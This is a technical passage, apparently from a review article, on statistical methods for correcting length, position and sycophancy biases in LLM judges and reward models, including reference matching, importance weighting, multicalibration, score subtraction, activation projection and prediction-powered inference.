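To test desirability, they kept information mass roughly constant and prompted GPT-4 for biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or rambling answers. All of these usually lost to its ordinary answers. Ordinary answers pasted three times over, which are longer but contain nothing new, also usually lost. To test information mass, they prompted for concise or detailed answers without requesting any change in desirability. Against the ordinary answers, the concise ones had a win rate of 16% and the detailed ones 66%.

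These experiments support the claim that both parts matter, but they don't test whether the parts are additive. They also don't show that judges ignore length itself, since triple pasting is an obvious defect. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that evaluators often prefer subtler padding.

Hu and colleagues then asked 25 people who work with language models to judge the same pairs as the LLM judge. The table gives GPT-4's win rates (%) under three prompts, the last of which asks for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers.

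| Prompt | Ordinary baseline: judge | Ordinary baseline: people | Length regression | Matched references: judge | Matched references: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Quality-enhancing | 70.2 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

With matched references, the judge's win rate was within 1.2 points of the human win rate in all three cases, and in six more with Llama and Qwen models. With the ordinary baseline, the gap was 2.3 to 5.4 points. This is good evidence that matching removes most of the judge's excess preference for length.

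Hu and colleagues also conclude that the length regression is unreliable, because its results differ from the human win rates by up to 24 points. That comparison is unfair, since people were judging answers of unequal length while the regression estimates the win rate at equal lengths. For GPT-4's three sets of answers, the regression is within 2 to 10 points of the human votes on matched pairs. But it overrates the concise answers from Llama and Qwen by about 18 and 22 points, so the criticism is partly justified for very short answers.

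The length matching is rough. GPT-4 wrote both the concise answers and their references, so a perfect match might be expected to give a preference rate near 50%, but people preferred the concise answers only 30% of the time. The references in the shortest range average 146 words, and the concise answers were probably shorter. Answers of similar length can also fall into different ranges. A 190-word answer is compared with a reference from the range that averages 146 words, but a 210-word answer is compared with one from the range that averages 355.

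This complicates a result about direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers. DPO lengthened the average answer of the largest TÜLU 2 model from 184 to 267 words and raised its win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval but 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. The gap suggests that about a sixth of the gain came from length, but AdapAlpaca may understate the real improvement because some of the longer answers must have moved into the next length range and been compared with longer references.

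Matching also assumes that the references are equally good at every length. GPT-4's 600–800-word references beat its ordinary answers 71% of the time, but its 800–1,000-word references did so only 67% of the time. A model that writes very long answers may therefore be compared with a weaker reference.

### Weighting a sample to resemble its target

When new comparisons are too expensive, an analyst can reweight the existing ones. Importance weighting gives more weight to cases that are rarer in the sample than in the target population, which is the set of outputs the analyst wants to know about.

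Let s(x) be the share of the sample with features x, t(x) the share of the target population with those features, and m(x) the average outcome among such cases. The average outcome in the target population is

Σ t(x) · m(x) = Σ s(x) · [t(x) / s(x)] · m(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the sample in which each case has the weight w(x) = t(x) / s(x). The derivation assumes that m(x) is the same in both populations and that the sample contains every kind of case that occurs in the target. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats these conditions as separate hypotheses, so a failed weighting procedure doesn't by itself show that m(x) has changed.

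Suppose a developer has 1,000 human-labelled answers, of which 980 are short and 20 are long. The evaluator overrates the short ones by 0.1 points on average and the long ones by 0.8, so its average error in the sample is 0.11. The developer wants to use the evaluator on a coding assistant that writes long answers half the time. To match that mix, the developer gives each short answer a weight of 0.5/0.98, or 0.51, and each long one 0.5/0.02, or 25. The weighted average error is 0.45, but the 20 long answers make up half the total weight. A two-point labelling mistake on one long answer would move the estimate by 0.05, compared with 0.001 for the same mistake on a short answer.

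The effective sample size puts a number on this loss of precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 12,755, or about 78, so the weighted estimate is roughly as precise as one from 78 equally weighted answers. Capping the weights at 5 would make the estimate steadier, but it would undo most of the correction, because the long answers would then make up only 17% of the total weight instead of half.

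The formula is a rule of thumb. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for weighting survey data, notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. That assumption fails in this example because long answers have both larger weights and larger errors. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the formula's derivation involves too many approximations for it to be a reasonable estimate.

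A high effective sample size can also be misleading. If the developer's sample had no long answers, every short answer would get the same weight and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000, although the sample would contain no information about half the target. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) encountered a version of this problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They took answers that one Llama model had written to 4,961 Arena prompts and reweighted them to estimate how other models would score. Each weight was the probability of the answer under the model being evaluated divided by its probability under the model that wrote it.

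For the new models, a smoothing step raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the sample to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked only 47% of model pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. One reason was that only between 19% and 49% of the old answers fell in the region that holds 90% of a new model's own answers. Another was that the computed probabilities were unreliable. Even for a copy of the original model, where all the weights should have been equal, the effective sample size before smoothing was only 26% of the sample.

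The length-balanced win rate is a form of importance weighting, with a target population in which half the answers are longer than the baseline's. In the truncation example, the result is badly wrong because the attacker picked the 34 intact answers for their quality, even though the effective sample size of 130 out of 805 is not alarmingly low.

### Correcting many groups at once

The number of strata grows quickly when a judge has several biases. Two answer positions, three length categories and four combinations of model family make 24 strata. Splitting each into ten levels of judge confidence makes 240, which leaves about three comparisons per stratum in a 709-comparison version of MT-Bench.

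Multicalibration corrects a judge's bias across overlapping groups without needing data for every combination of groups. A judge is calibrated if, whenever it gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, people prefer that answer 70% of the time. A judge can be calibrated on average and still be biased. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 70% chance in 200 comparisons. In the 100 where the first answer is longer, people prefer it 55 times, and in the other 100 they prefer it 85 times. The total is 140 out of 200, or 70%, but the judge is 15 points too favourable to the longer answers.

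*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, a fairness standard for predictions about people that requires approximate calibration within every sufficiently large group in a chosen collection. Its algorithm finds a group and confidence level where the predictions are miscalibrated, shifts those predictions, and repeats. Each substantial shift reduces the squared error, so the process eventually stops, and the final predictor's squared error is no higher than the original's.

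*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to LLM judges. Its method, CaLLM, works in four steps:

1. The judge reads a prompt and two answers and states its confidence that the first is better.
2. A language model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
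3. An algorithm called MCGrad uses human-labelled comparisons to learn where the judge's confidence is too high or too low, based on those numbers and the confidence itself.
4. CaLLM applies the learned correction to new comparisons, leaving the judge unchanged.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm developed at Meta, where hundreds of production models use it. Each round fits a set of small decision trees to the remaining errors and adds their correction to the prediction. The trees search for the groups to correct, so users don't have to list them. The next round takes the corrected prediction as an input, because correcting predictions for one group can make them worse for another. The rounds stop when predictions on held-out data no longer improve. If even the first round makes them worse, the algorithm returns the original predictions.

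CaLLM's main guarantee limits the bias in any group, which the paper defines as the largest gap, at any level of confidence, between the judge's average confidence and the human preference rate. In simplified form,

bias in a group ≤ (remaining calibration error + error the embedding misses) / (group's share of comparisons)

A group's share is calculated only from comparisons at the relevant confidence level. If the numerator is 0.005, the limit is 1 percentage point for a group with half of those comparisons but 25 points for a group with 2% of them, so the guarantee is weak for rare groups. The second term in the numerator is small if the embedding captures either group membership or where the judge makes errors, and it disappears if the analyst adds group membership as an input.

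A second theorem shows that CaLLM improves accuracy as long as the gain from reversing some of the judge's decisions exceeds the allowance for remaining calibration error. Suppose its corrected confidence in each new choice is 60%. If that confidence is right, the new choices agree with people 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the old ones, a net gain of 20 correct decisions per 100 reversals.

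### How well CaLLM worked

The paper tested CaLLM on five datasets, with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. The table shows the calibration error (%) in the worst length group.

| Dataset (comparisons) | Raw judge | Length regression | CaLLM | CaLLM with named groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU, safety prompts (73,900) | 22.5 | 21.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Arena votes (53,800) | 16.2 | 13.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
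| PPE, multilingual votes (10,200) | 16.1 | 14.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench (3,000) | 13.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench (709) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

CaLLM had lower error than the raw judge and four existing corrections in 11 of 14 tests, which covered length bias, position bias and favouritism toward the judge's own model family. The three exceptions were on the two smallest datasets. Naming the groups helped most with length bias, but it requires knowing the biases in advance.

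The comparison with length regression favors CaLLM, because CaLLM learns from human labels while the regression uses only the judge's own preferences. Platt scaling is a fairer baseline because it uses the same labels to fit one correction for all comparisons. On PKU, Platt scaling cut the position error from 12.3% to 5.3%, much of the way to CaLLM's 2.8%. But it left the length error at 18.6%, against CaLLM's 5.6%, so correcting by group makes a large difference for length.

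CaLLM also raised the judge's agreement with the human labels by 4.6 percentage points on average, and from 63% to 69% on PKU. Some of this gain may come from the trees learning what a dataset's labellers like, or which models tend to win there, rather than from removing bias. They are trained on tens of thousands of human choices, with a summary of both answers for each. The paper tested CaLLM on new prompts, but always from the dataset that supplied the labels.

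CaLLM also differs from a length regression in its target, which is to match the human labels. If voters favour long answers, the corrected judge will favour them too.

### The assumptions these methods share

Multicalibration can make reweighting unnecessary. If an evaluator's errors average zero in every length group, they also average zero in any mixture of those groups. *HappyMap* (2023) describes a formal version of this result, in which a predictor that is multicalibrated for a class of weighting functions does about as well on a new population as reweighting with the best function in the class. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites experiments in which such predictors matched or beat reweighting.

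All of these methods need overlap. Matching can create it by generating new references, but the others depend on existing cases, which is one reason CaLLM achieved so little on MT-Bench.

These methods also need some measurement of the features that define the groups. AdapAlpaca matches on word count, so it doesn't correct for flattery. CaLLM can correct a bias that nobody has named, but only if the embedding contains some trace of it. The paper proves that a judge can be perfectly calibrated on everything the embedding captures and still be biased for a group it doesn't capture.

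Finally, the evaluator's errors must be stable within each group. In the coding-assistant example, the evaluator might overrate the 20 long answers by 0.8 points because they are padded essays, but overrate the assistant's long answers by only 0.2 because they are mostly working code. The true average error would then be 0.15, but the weighted estimate would still be 0.45. Neither the weights nor the effective sample size would reveal the mistake, so the developer would have to collect human labels for some of the assistant's own answers.

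## Subtracting estimated bias from reward-model scores

Developers who use a reward model to select answers or train models need a corrected score for each answer, so a corrected win rate is of little use to them. The simplest way to correct each score is to subtract a penalty for the answer's length.

### The fixed length penalty

corrected score = raw score − λ × length

The developer picks the constant λ. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a test with λ = 0.001 per character, so 1,000 extra characters lowered the score by one point. A language model trained on the penalised scores wrote answers about 42% shorter than one trained on the raw scores. It had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval (38.1% versus 31.3%) but a lower score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark without a length control (22.1 versus 29.1). The lower score could mean either that Arena-Hard favours long answers or that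 the shorter answers were worse. R-DPO, a variant of DPO covered in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), builds the same penalty into the training objective.

One value of λ can't suit every reward model, because their scores have different scales. Huang and colleagues applied the 0.001 penalty to a range of models. Eurus-RM-7b gives scores from roughly −1,000 to 1,000, and the penalty left its rank correlation between length and score unchanged at 0.31. OffsetBias started with almost no length preference, and the penalty gave it a bias toward short answers, moving its correlation from −0.04 to −0.30.

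In reinforcement learning, the length penalty also rewards brevity in itself. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, point out that the penalty still affects training when the task reward barely distinguishes the sampled answers. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, for example, the shortest one gets the highest reward. Every penalty strength they tried made answers shorten rapidly and lowered task rewards. They instead divide the reward by 1 + α × (length / average length), so that a wrong answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from being short. This only works if rewards are never negative, and many reward models give negative scores. Dividing a negative score by a larger number moves it closer to zero, which favours the longer answer.

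### Fitting the length effect

Huang and colleagues estimate the length effect from the reward model's own scores, without human labels:

1. For each answer, find the answers closest to it in length. A setting called the bandwidth determines what share of the batch to use, by default one third.
2. Weight each of these neighbours by (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its difference in length from the answer and D is the largest such difference in the group. A neighbour half as far away as the farthest one gets a weight of 0.67.
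3. Fit a weighted straight line to the neighbours' scores and read off its value at the answer's own length. Across all answers, these values trace a curve of the typical score at each length.
4. Repeat the fit three times, giving less weight to answers far from the curve, so that a few extreme scores can't bend it.
5. Subtract the curve's value from each raw score.

What remains is the residual, which is how much better or worse an answer scored than is typical for its length. The procedure, called locally weighted regression, corrects 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor. (*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a small trained model to fit the curve instead.)

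In an invented example, answer A has 400 characters and scores 1.2, while answer B has 1,800 characters and scores 1.9. The raw scores give B a 67% chance of winning. If the curve's value is 0.3 at 400 characters and 1.4 at 1,800, the residuals are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, and B's chance drops to 40%. The fixed penalty would reduce A's score to 0.8 and B's to 0.1. It subtracts 1.4 points more from B than from A, although the typical difference between those lengths on the curve is only 1.1.

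### What the subtraction assumes

The method makes three assumptions. The batch must contain enough answers at every length, or parts of the curve will depend on only a few scores. The bias must change gradually with length, because the fit would smooth over a sudden jump. Most importantly, expected true quality must not vary with length.

If longer answers are better on average, the subtraction also removes real quality, as a leaderboard regression does. Suppose 1,800-character answers really are 0.6 points better than 400-character ones. Then only 0.5 of the curve's 1.1-point rise is bias. B should still lead by 0.2, so the correction has reversed a correct verdict. Huang and colleagues report that the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02 after the correction, but the method produces that result whether the correlation came from bias or from quality.

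They consider the assumption valid for a general mix of prompts, but not for a set in which every prompt asks for a concise answer. For such cases they multiply the subtracted amount by a constant, γ. A γ of 1 removes the whole estimated effect, and 0.5 removes half. Choosing γ requires outside knowledge of how length relates to quality.

Labelled answers can help separate bias from real differences in quality. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an evaluator that predicts whether solutions to maths problems are correct, which software can check. Its average score was 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions and 0.13 for those that hit the length limit, but the share that were correct fell just as steeply, from 0.92 to 0.14. Subtracting a single length curve from all the scores would therefore have removed mostly real information. The evaluator was also biased,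 since longer solutions scored lower even among correct ones. The researchers used 512 labelled solutions to estimate the length effect separately for correct and incorrect solutions, which preserves the gap between the two groups. The correction was imperfect. The correlation between score and length shrank from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct solutions, but went from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones.

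### How well the curve worked

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Correction | Average change | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | +2.18 | +5.97 | −1.76 |
| Fitted curve | +2.93 | +9.01 | −1.03 |
| Fixed penalty, then curve | +3.11 | +9.22 | −1.02 |

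The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from using the penalty and the curve together. Four models lost accuracy with that combination, and five did with the curve alone. Fitting a curve to the amount of formatting instead of length gained 1.86 points. Correcting length and formatting together gained 2.58, less than correcting length alone, perhaps because the two features overlap.

Part of the improvement comes from RewardBench itself. Always choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% in its hardest chat category, so almost any correction toward short answers will help. When Huang and colleagues varied γ, the average gain peaked at γ = 1.4, which subtracts more than the entire estimated bias.

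Huang and colleagues tested the correction on AlpacaEval in a way that doesn't depend on the benchmark's preferred length. They used eight reward models to score models prompted for concise, standard or verbose answers. The correction reduced the relative spread of a model's win rates across the three prompts from 21–38% to 9–12%.

They also used corrected scores to choose preferred and rejected answers for DPO, with two language models and two reward models. The curve raised length-controlled win rates by 7 to 10 points over raw scores. The fixed penalty produced most of that gain, with win rates 1 to 4 points below the curve's. DPO had lowered the language models' average score on eight standard benchmarks, and the curve recovered between a third and two thirds of the loss.

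*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports a similar experiment with less favourable results. The curve again raised length-controlled win rates in all four pairings, but only by 1 to 5 points, and the fixed penalty did better in every pairing. Raw win rates fell in three of the four pairings, by as much as 7 points. Length-controlled win rates already discount length, so they are the measure most likely to overstate the benefit of a length correction.

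In their results on another benchmark, RM-Bench, the curve overcorrected the reward model FsfairX. Before the correction, FsfairX was right on 88.4% of pairs in which the more elaborately styled answer was better and 49.8% of pairs in which it was worse. Afterwards it was right on 59.6% and 80.1%, so a 39-point advantage for stylish answers had become a 20-point disadvantage. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, whereas the fixed penalty, which corrected less, raised it to 73.0%. For a second reward model, the curve brought the two figures almost level, at 69.5% and 67.0%. The curve can also overcorrect under best-of-N selection, where *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that four of five corrected reward models favoured shorter answers.

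### Questions that call for long answers

A uniform correction may be wrong for individual questions even if it captures the average length effect exactly. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy.

They trained reward models on WebGPT, a collection of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. They call a comparison "length-sensitive" if people chose the longer answer and "length-neutral" if people chose the shorter one.

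| Reward model | Overall accuracy (%) | Errors when people chose the longer answer (%) | Errors when people chose the shorter answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 59.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| Trained with a separate length score | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| Adaptive | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

The rise in errors from 19.5% to about 45% is weaker evidence against uniform correction than it looks, because it follows largely from how they split the data. Any correction that weakens a preference for long answers will make more errors on pairs where people chose the long one, whether or not the question called for a long answer. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence. The two uniformly corrected models had almost no correlation between score and length, but they agreed with people less often than the ordinary model did. If people also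 overvalue length, some of that lost agreement does not make the models worse. Both corrections were made during training, but Huang and colleagues' subtraction also aims for zero correlation, so the objection applies to it as well.

The adaptive model computes a quality score and a length score for each answer, then predicts from the prompt how much the length score should count. Bu and colleagues used it to train a language model, which GPT-4o compared with one trained using the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred the language model trained with the adaptive model 37% of the time and the other 28% of the time. In the same comparison, it preferred the model trained with length-balanced data 25% of the time and the ordinary reward model's language model 45% of the time.

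Fitting a separate curve to the finished scores for each type of question would not by itself give the same benefit, because each curve would still mix bias with any real benefit of length. The developer would also have to vary γ by type of question, which again requires human judgments.

### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues use counterfactual pairs to find where the reward model represents a feature, then remove that part of the representation. They therefore don't infer the bias from the answers that happen to be in a batch.

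Before a reward model produces a score, it converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the activations h. Fein and colleagues collected the activations for correct solutions to school maths problems and for verbose rewrites of the same solutions. They subtracted the average activations of the concise solutions from those of the verbose ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. To correct a new answer, they compute

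h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the activations extend in the verbosity direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. The usual setting, α = 1, removes all of it. The model then computes its score from the adjusted activations, h′. To correct several biases at once, the method makes their directions perpendicular to one another and removes each in turn.

In most reward models, the last step multiplies the activations by a fixed set of weights w, so the corrected score is

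w·h − α(p·h)(w·p)

The projection therefore also subtracts an estimated bias from the raw score. Suppose w·p is 0.2, so the model rewards verbosity. A verbose answer with p·h = 5 loses 1 point, and a concise one with p·h = 1 loses 0.2. If the model penalises verbosity, w·p is negative and the verbose answer gains points.

The method combines data intervention with statistical adjustment. It uses counterfactual data to locate the bias and a post-hoc operation to remove it without retraining. Quality can be related to length across a batch, but the responses in each pair must differ only in the intended feature. The verbose rewrites also explain each step more fully, which doesn't matter when responses are judged only on whether the final answer is correct, but could matter to a student. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which someone renting an evaluator from another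 company usually lacks.

### What the projection fixed

Fein and colleagues tested how often reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one when the correct solution was either concise (about 171 words) or verbose (about 477 words). An unbiased model should do equally well in both cases. The table shows accuracy before and after the projection.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution (%) | Verbose correct solution (%) |
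|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa, an older model, favoured verbosity. The other four penalised it, probably because their developers had trained them on data meant to remove length bias. Yet on RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, all four tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Subtracting a curve fitted to those scores would remove this correlation as if it were a bias toward length, which could increase the penalty on verbose solutions. The projection instead raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

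For DeBERTa, the projection cut the correlation between length and score on RewardBench2 from 0.611 to 0.067, even though the verbosity direction came only from maths problems. But removing the bias did not enable the model to recognise correct answers. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 26.4% before the projection and 24.2% after it, and its corrected accuracy on the maths test was slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

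Across the five reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues' formal test rules out a loss of more than five points, but this is a loose standard because the top five models on the leaderboard are about five points apart. The individual results are more reassuring, since none of the four newer models lost more than 1.9 points.

The projection also removed almost all of the penalty for expressing uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. The projection reduced position bias too, but less consistently.

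Shinoda and colleagues also intervene inside the reward model, but they select individual neurons whose activity correlates with features such as length or bold text, then fix those neurons at their median values. This changed under 2% of neurons and mostly avoided the curve's large losses on RM-Bench, though partly because it corrected so little. FsfairX's accuracy on pairs where the stylish answer was worse fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

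### Why sycophancy resisted

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question, as if the user had written "I think the answer is 12". Agreement is harmful when the suggestion is wrong and the reward model would have chosen correctly without it, and helpful when the suggestion is right and the model would otherwise have been wrong. The models sided with a wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they could answer unaided.

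Fein and colleagues then found a direction that separated agreement from disagreement and projected it out. Averaged over the five reward models and four datasets, harmful agreement fell from 44% to 38%, but helpful agreement fell from 51% to 27%. In one of the clearest cases, Skywork-Qwen-8B's harmful agreement on the BigBench dataset dropped from 36.5% to 16.0%, while its helpful agreement dropped from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the maths dataset, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures, with harmful agreement rising from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement falling from 96.3% to 27.6%.

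The contrasting pairs differ in whether the answer agrees with the user, and agreement can be right or wrong. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations to tell harmful from helpful agreement, but it did little better than chance on some models and only moderately well on the best. Removing one direction therefore makes a reward model less responsive to all users' suggestions, including correct ones.

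## Correcting automated graders with human-labelled samples

Most of the corrections described so far require an analyst to know which feature biases the evaluator. A developer who only needs an accurate average, such as a model's pass rate or win rate, can correct the grader without knowing this. People label a random sample of the answers, and the developer compares their labels with the automated grader's scores for the same answers to estimate how far off the grader's average is. The comparison includes the grader's errors whether they come from length, flattery or something nobody has thought of.

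### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Suppose an LLM judge marks each answer correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of correct answers, then

observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts correct answers that pass, and the second counts incorrect answers that pass by mistake. Solving for θ gives

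θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using results from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 66% of a model's answers, the true pass rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct, and the judge passes 540 of them. It also passes 120 of the 400 incorrect answers, for a total of 660.

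The same judge's two kinds of error cancel when 75% of answers are correct, so it overrates models below that level and underrates models above it. It would give a pass rate of 42% to a model that is right 20% of the time, and 87% to one that is right 95% of the time.

### Why a weak judge is hard to correct

The denominator of the estimator is known as Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

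J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. The observed difference between two models' pass rates equals the true difference multiplied by J. The two models above are really 75 points apart, but their observed pass rates differ by only 0.6 × 75 = 45 points.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator undoes the shrinkage by dividing by J, but this also magnifies sampling error in the observed pass rate. A one-point error becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and 5 points when J is 0.2. Sensitivity and specificity usually have to be estimated from a calibration set, and dividing by J magnifies the errors in those estimates too.

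Low values of J occur in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two judges marking two models' answers to exam questions. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in maths and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology. The 95% interval for the lowest value ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so that judge may have been no better than chance at marking that model's biology answers. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for the same model's biology accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

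Choosing which answers to label can reduce the error somewhat. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot set, then calculate how many correct and incorrect answers to add. If the judge in the example passed 90% of answers, their rule would require about five correct answers for every incorrect one, because most of the uncertainty would come from the sensitivity. Another advantage of the estimator is that sensitivity and specificity may stay the same when the share of correct answers changes, or even when the developer switches models.

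### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the judge's average error directly, without using sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) works in three steps:

1. Average the judge's scores over a large set of unlabelled answers.
2. On a smaller labelled set, subtract each human label from the judge's score and average the differences. They call this average the rectifier.
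3. Subtract the rectifier from the first average.

Suppose the judge passes 66% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. People label 200 more from the same pool and find 122 correct (61%), while the judge passes 136 of those 200 (68%). The rectifier is the 7-point difference, and subtracting it from 66% gives a corrected pass rate of 59%.

The method works because the judge's average cancels out. The first step estimates the judge's average over the whole pool. The second estimates that average minus the human average, so subtracting the second result from the first leaves an estimate of the human average. The method doesn't depend on why the judge makes mistakes, and it works just as well for marks out of 25 as for passes and fails.

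However, the labelled answers must be a random sample from the same pool as the unlabelled ones. If the developer labels only the easy cases, the rectifier will miss the judge's errors on the hard ones. The human labels must also be right because, as with CaLLM, any bias in them carries over into the correction.

With m labelled answers and N unlabelled ones, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human) / m + variance of judge / N)

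N is usually large, so the width depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary from answer to answer. A judge that gives every answer two marks too many is therefore easier to correct than one whose marks are sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low.

### The tuning weight in PPI++

A judge with erratic errors can make the PPI estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by adding a tuning weight, λ:

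estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The difference in brackets indicates whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard. In the example, the judge passed 68% of the labelled answers and 66% of the others, so the labelled sample was probably a little easy and the human figure of 61% is probably a little high. The weight λ determines how much to lower it.

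Since both sets are random samples from one pool, the difference in brackets is zero on average. Any fixed λ therefore leaves the estimate unbiased, and the choice affects only its precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best value as

λ = N / (N + m) × covariance(human, judge) / variance(judge)

For pass/fail grades, the second fraction is the share of answers the judge passes that are really correct, minus the share of answers it fails that are correct. For the judge in the example, these shares are 82% and 18%, so the fraction is 0.64 and λ is 0.63. The estimate is then 61 − 0.63 × 2, or 59.7%. If the judge were useless, the two shares would be equal, λ would be zero, and the estimate would be the human average. A low J is therefore much less harmful here than in the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which divides by J.

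In practice λ has to come from the data as well, and an estimate from a handful of labels can be badly off.

### How the estimators compare

The table applies all the methods to the same example. The estimates come from the 200 labelled answers described above, assuming the judge passed 110 of the 122 correct answers and 26 of the 78 incorrect ones. The margins of error come from standard variance formulas for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

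| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 61.0% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 57.5% | ±8.7 points |
| PPI | 59.0% | ±5.9 points |
| PPI++ | 59.7% | ±5.4 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimator is less precise here than the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the estimator to beat labels alone. In the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct and judge scores are unlimited, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be correct about 85% of the time. PPI requires 75%. PPI++ is more precise than labels alone with any judge that is better than chance, at least in large samples. When Lee and colleagues measured seven LLM judges against Arena votes, none was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimator to beat labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval,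 which is easier.

Chen and colleagues compared the estimators in simulations with 2,000 answers, of which people had labelled about 20, 100 or 200. They varied the true pass rate from 10% to 90%, and sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8. For each combination they generated 1,000 datasets and counted how often a 90% interval contained the true rate (its coverage). Intervals based on raw judge scores usually had far too little coverage, while all the corrected methods came close to 90% or exceeded it. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ ones. With only 20 labels, the calibration set might contain just three correct answers, far too few to measure sensitivity.

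The next experiment used real Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, picked winners for the same answers. In each of 1,000 random splits, 10% of the votes served as human labels and the rest as the test set. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the raw judge intervals never contained the true win rate. PPI++ had close to 90% coverage with intervals 27 to 30 points wide. PPI intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is almost useless for telling which model is better.

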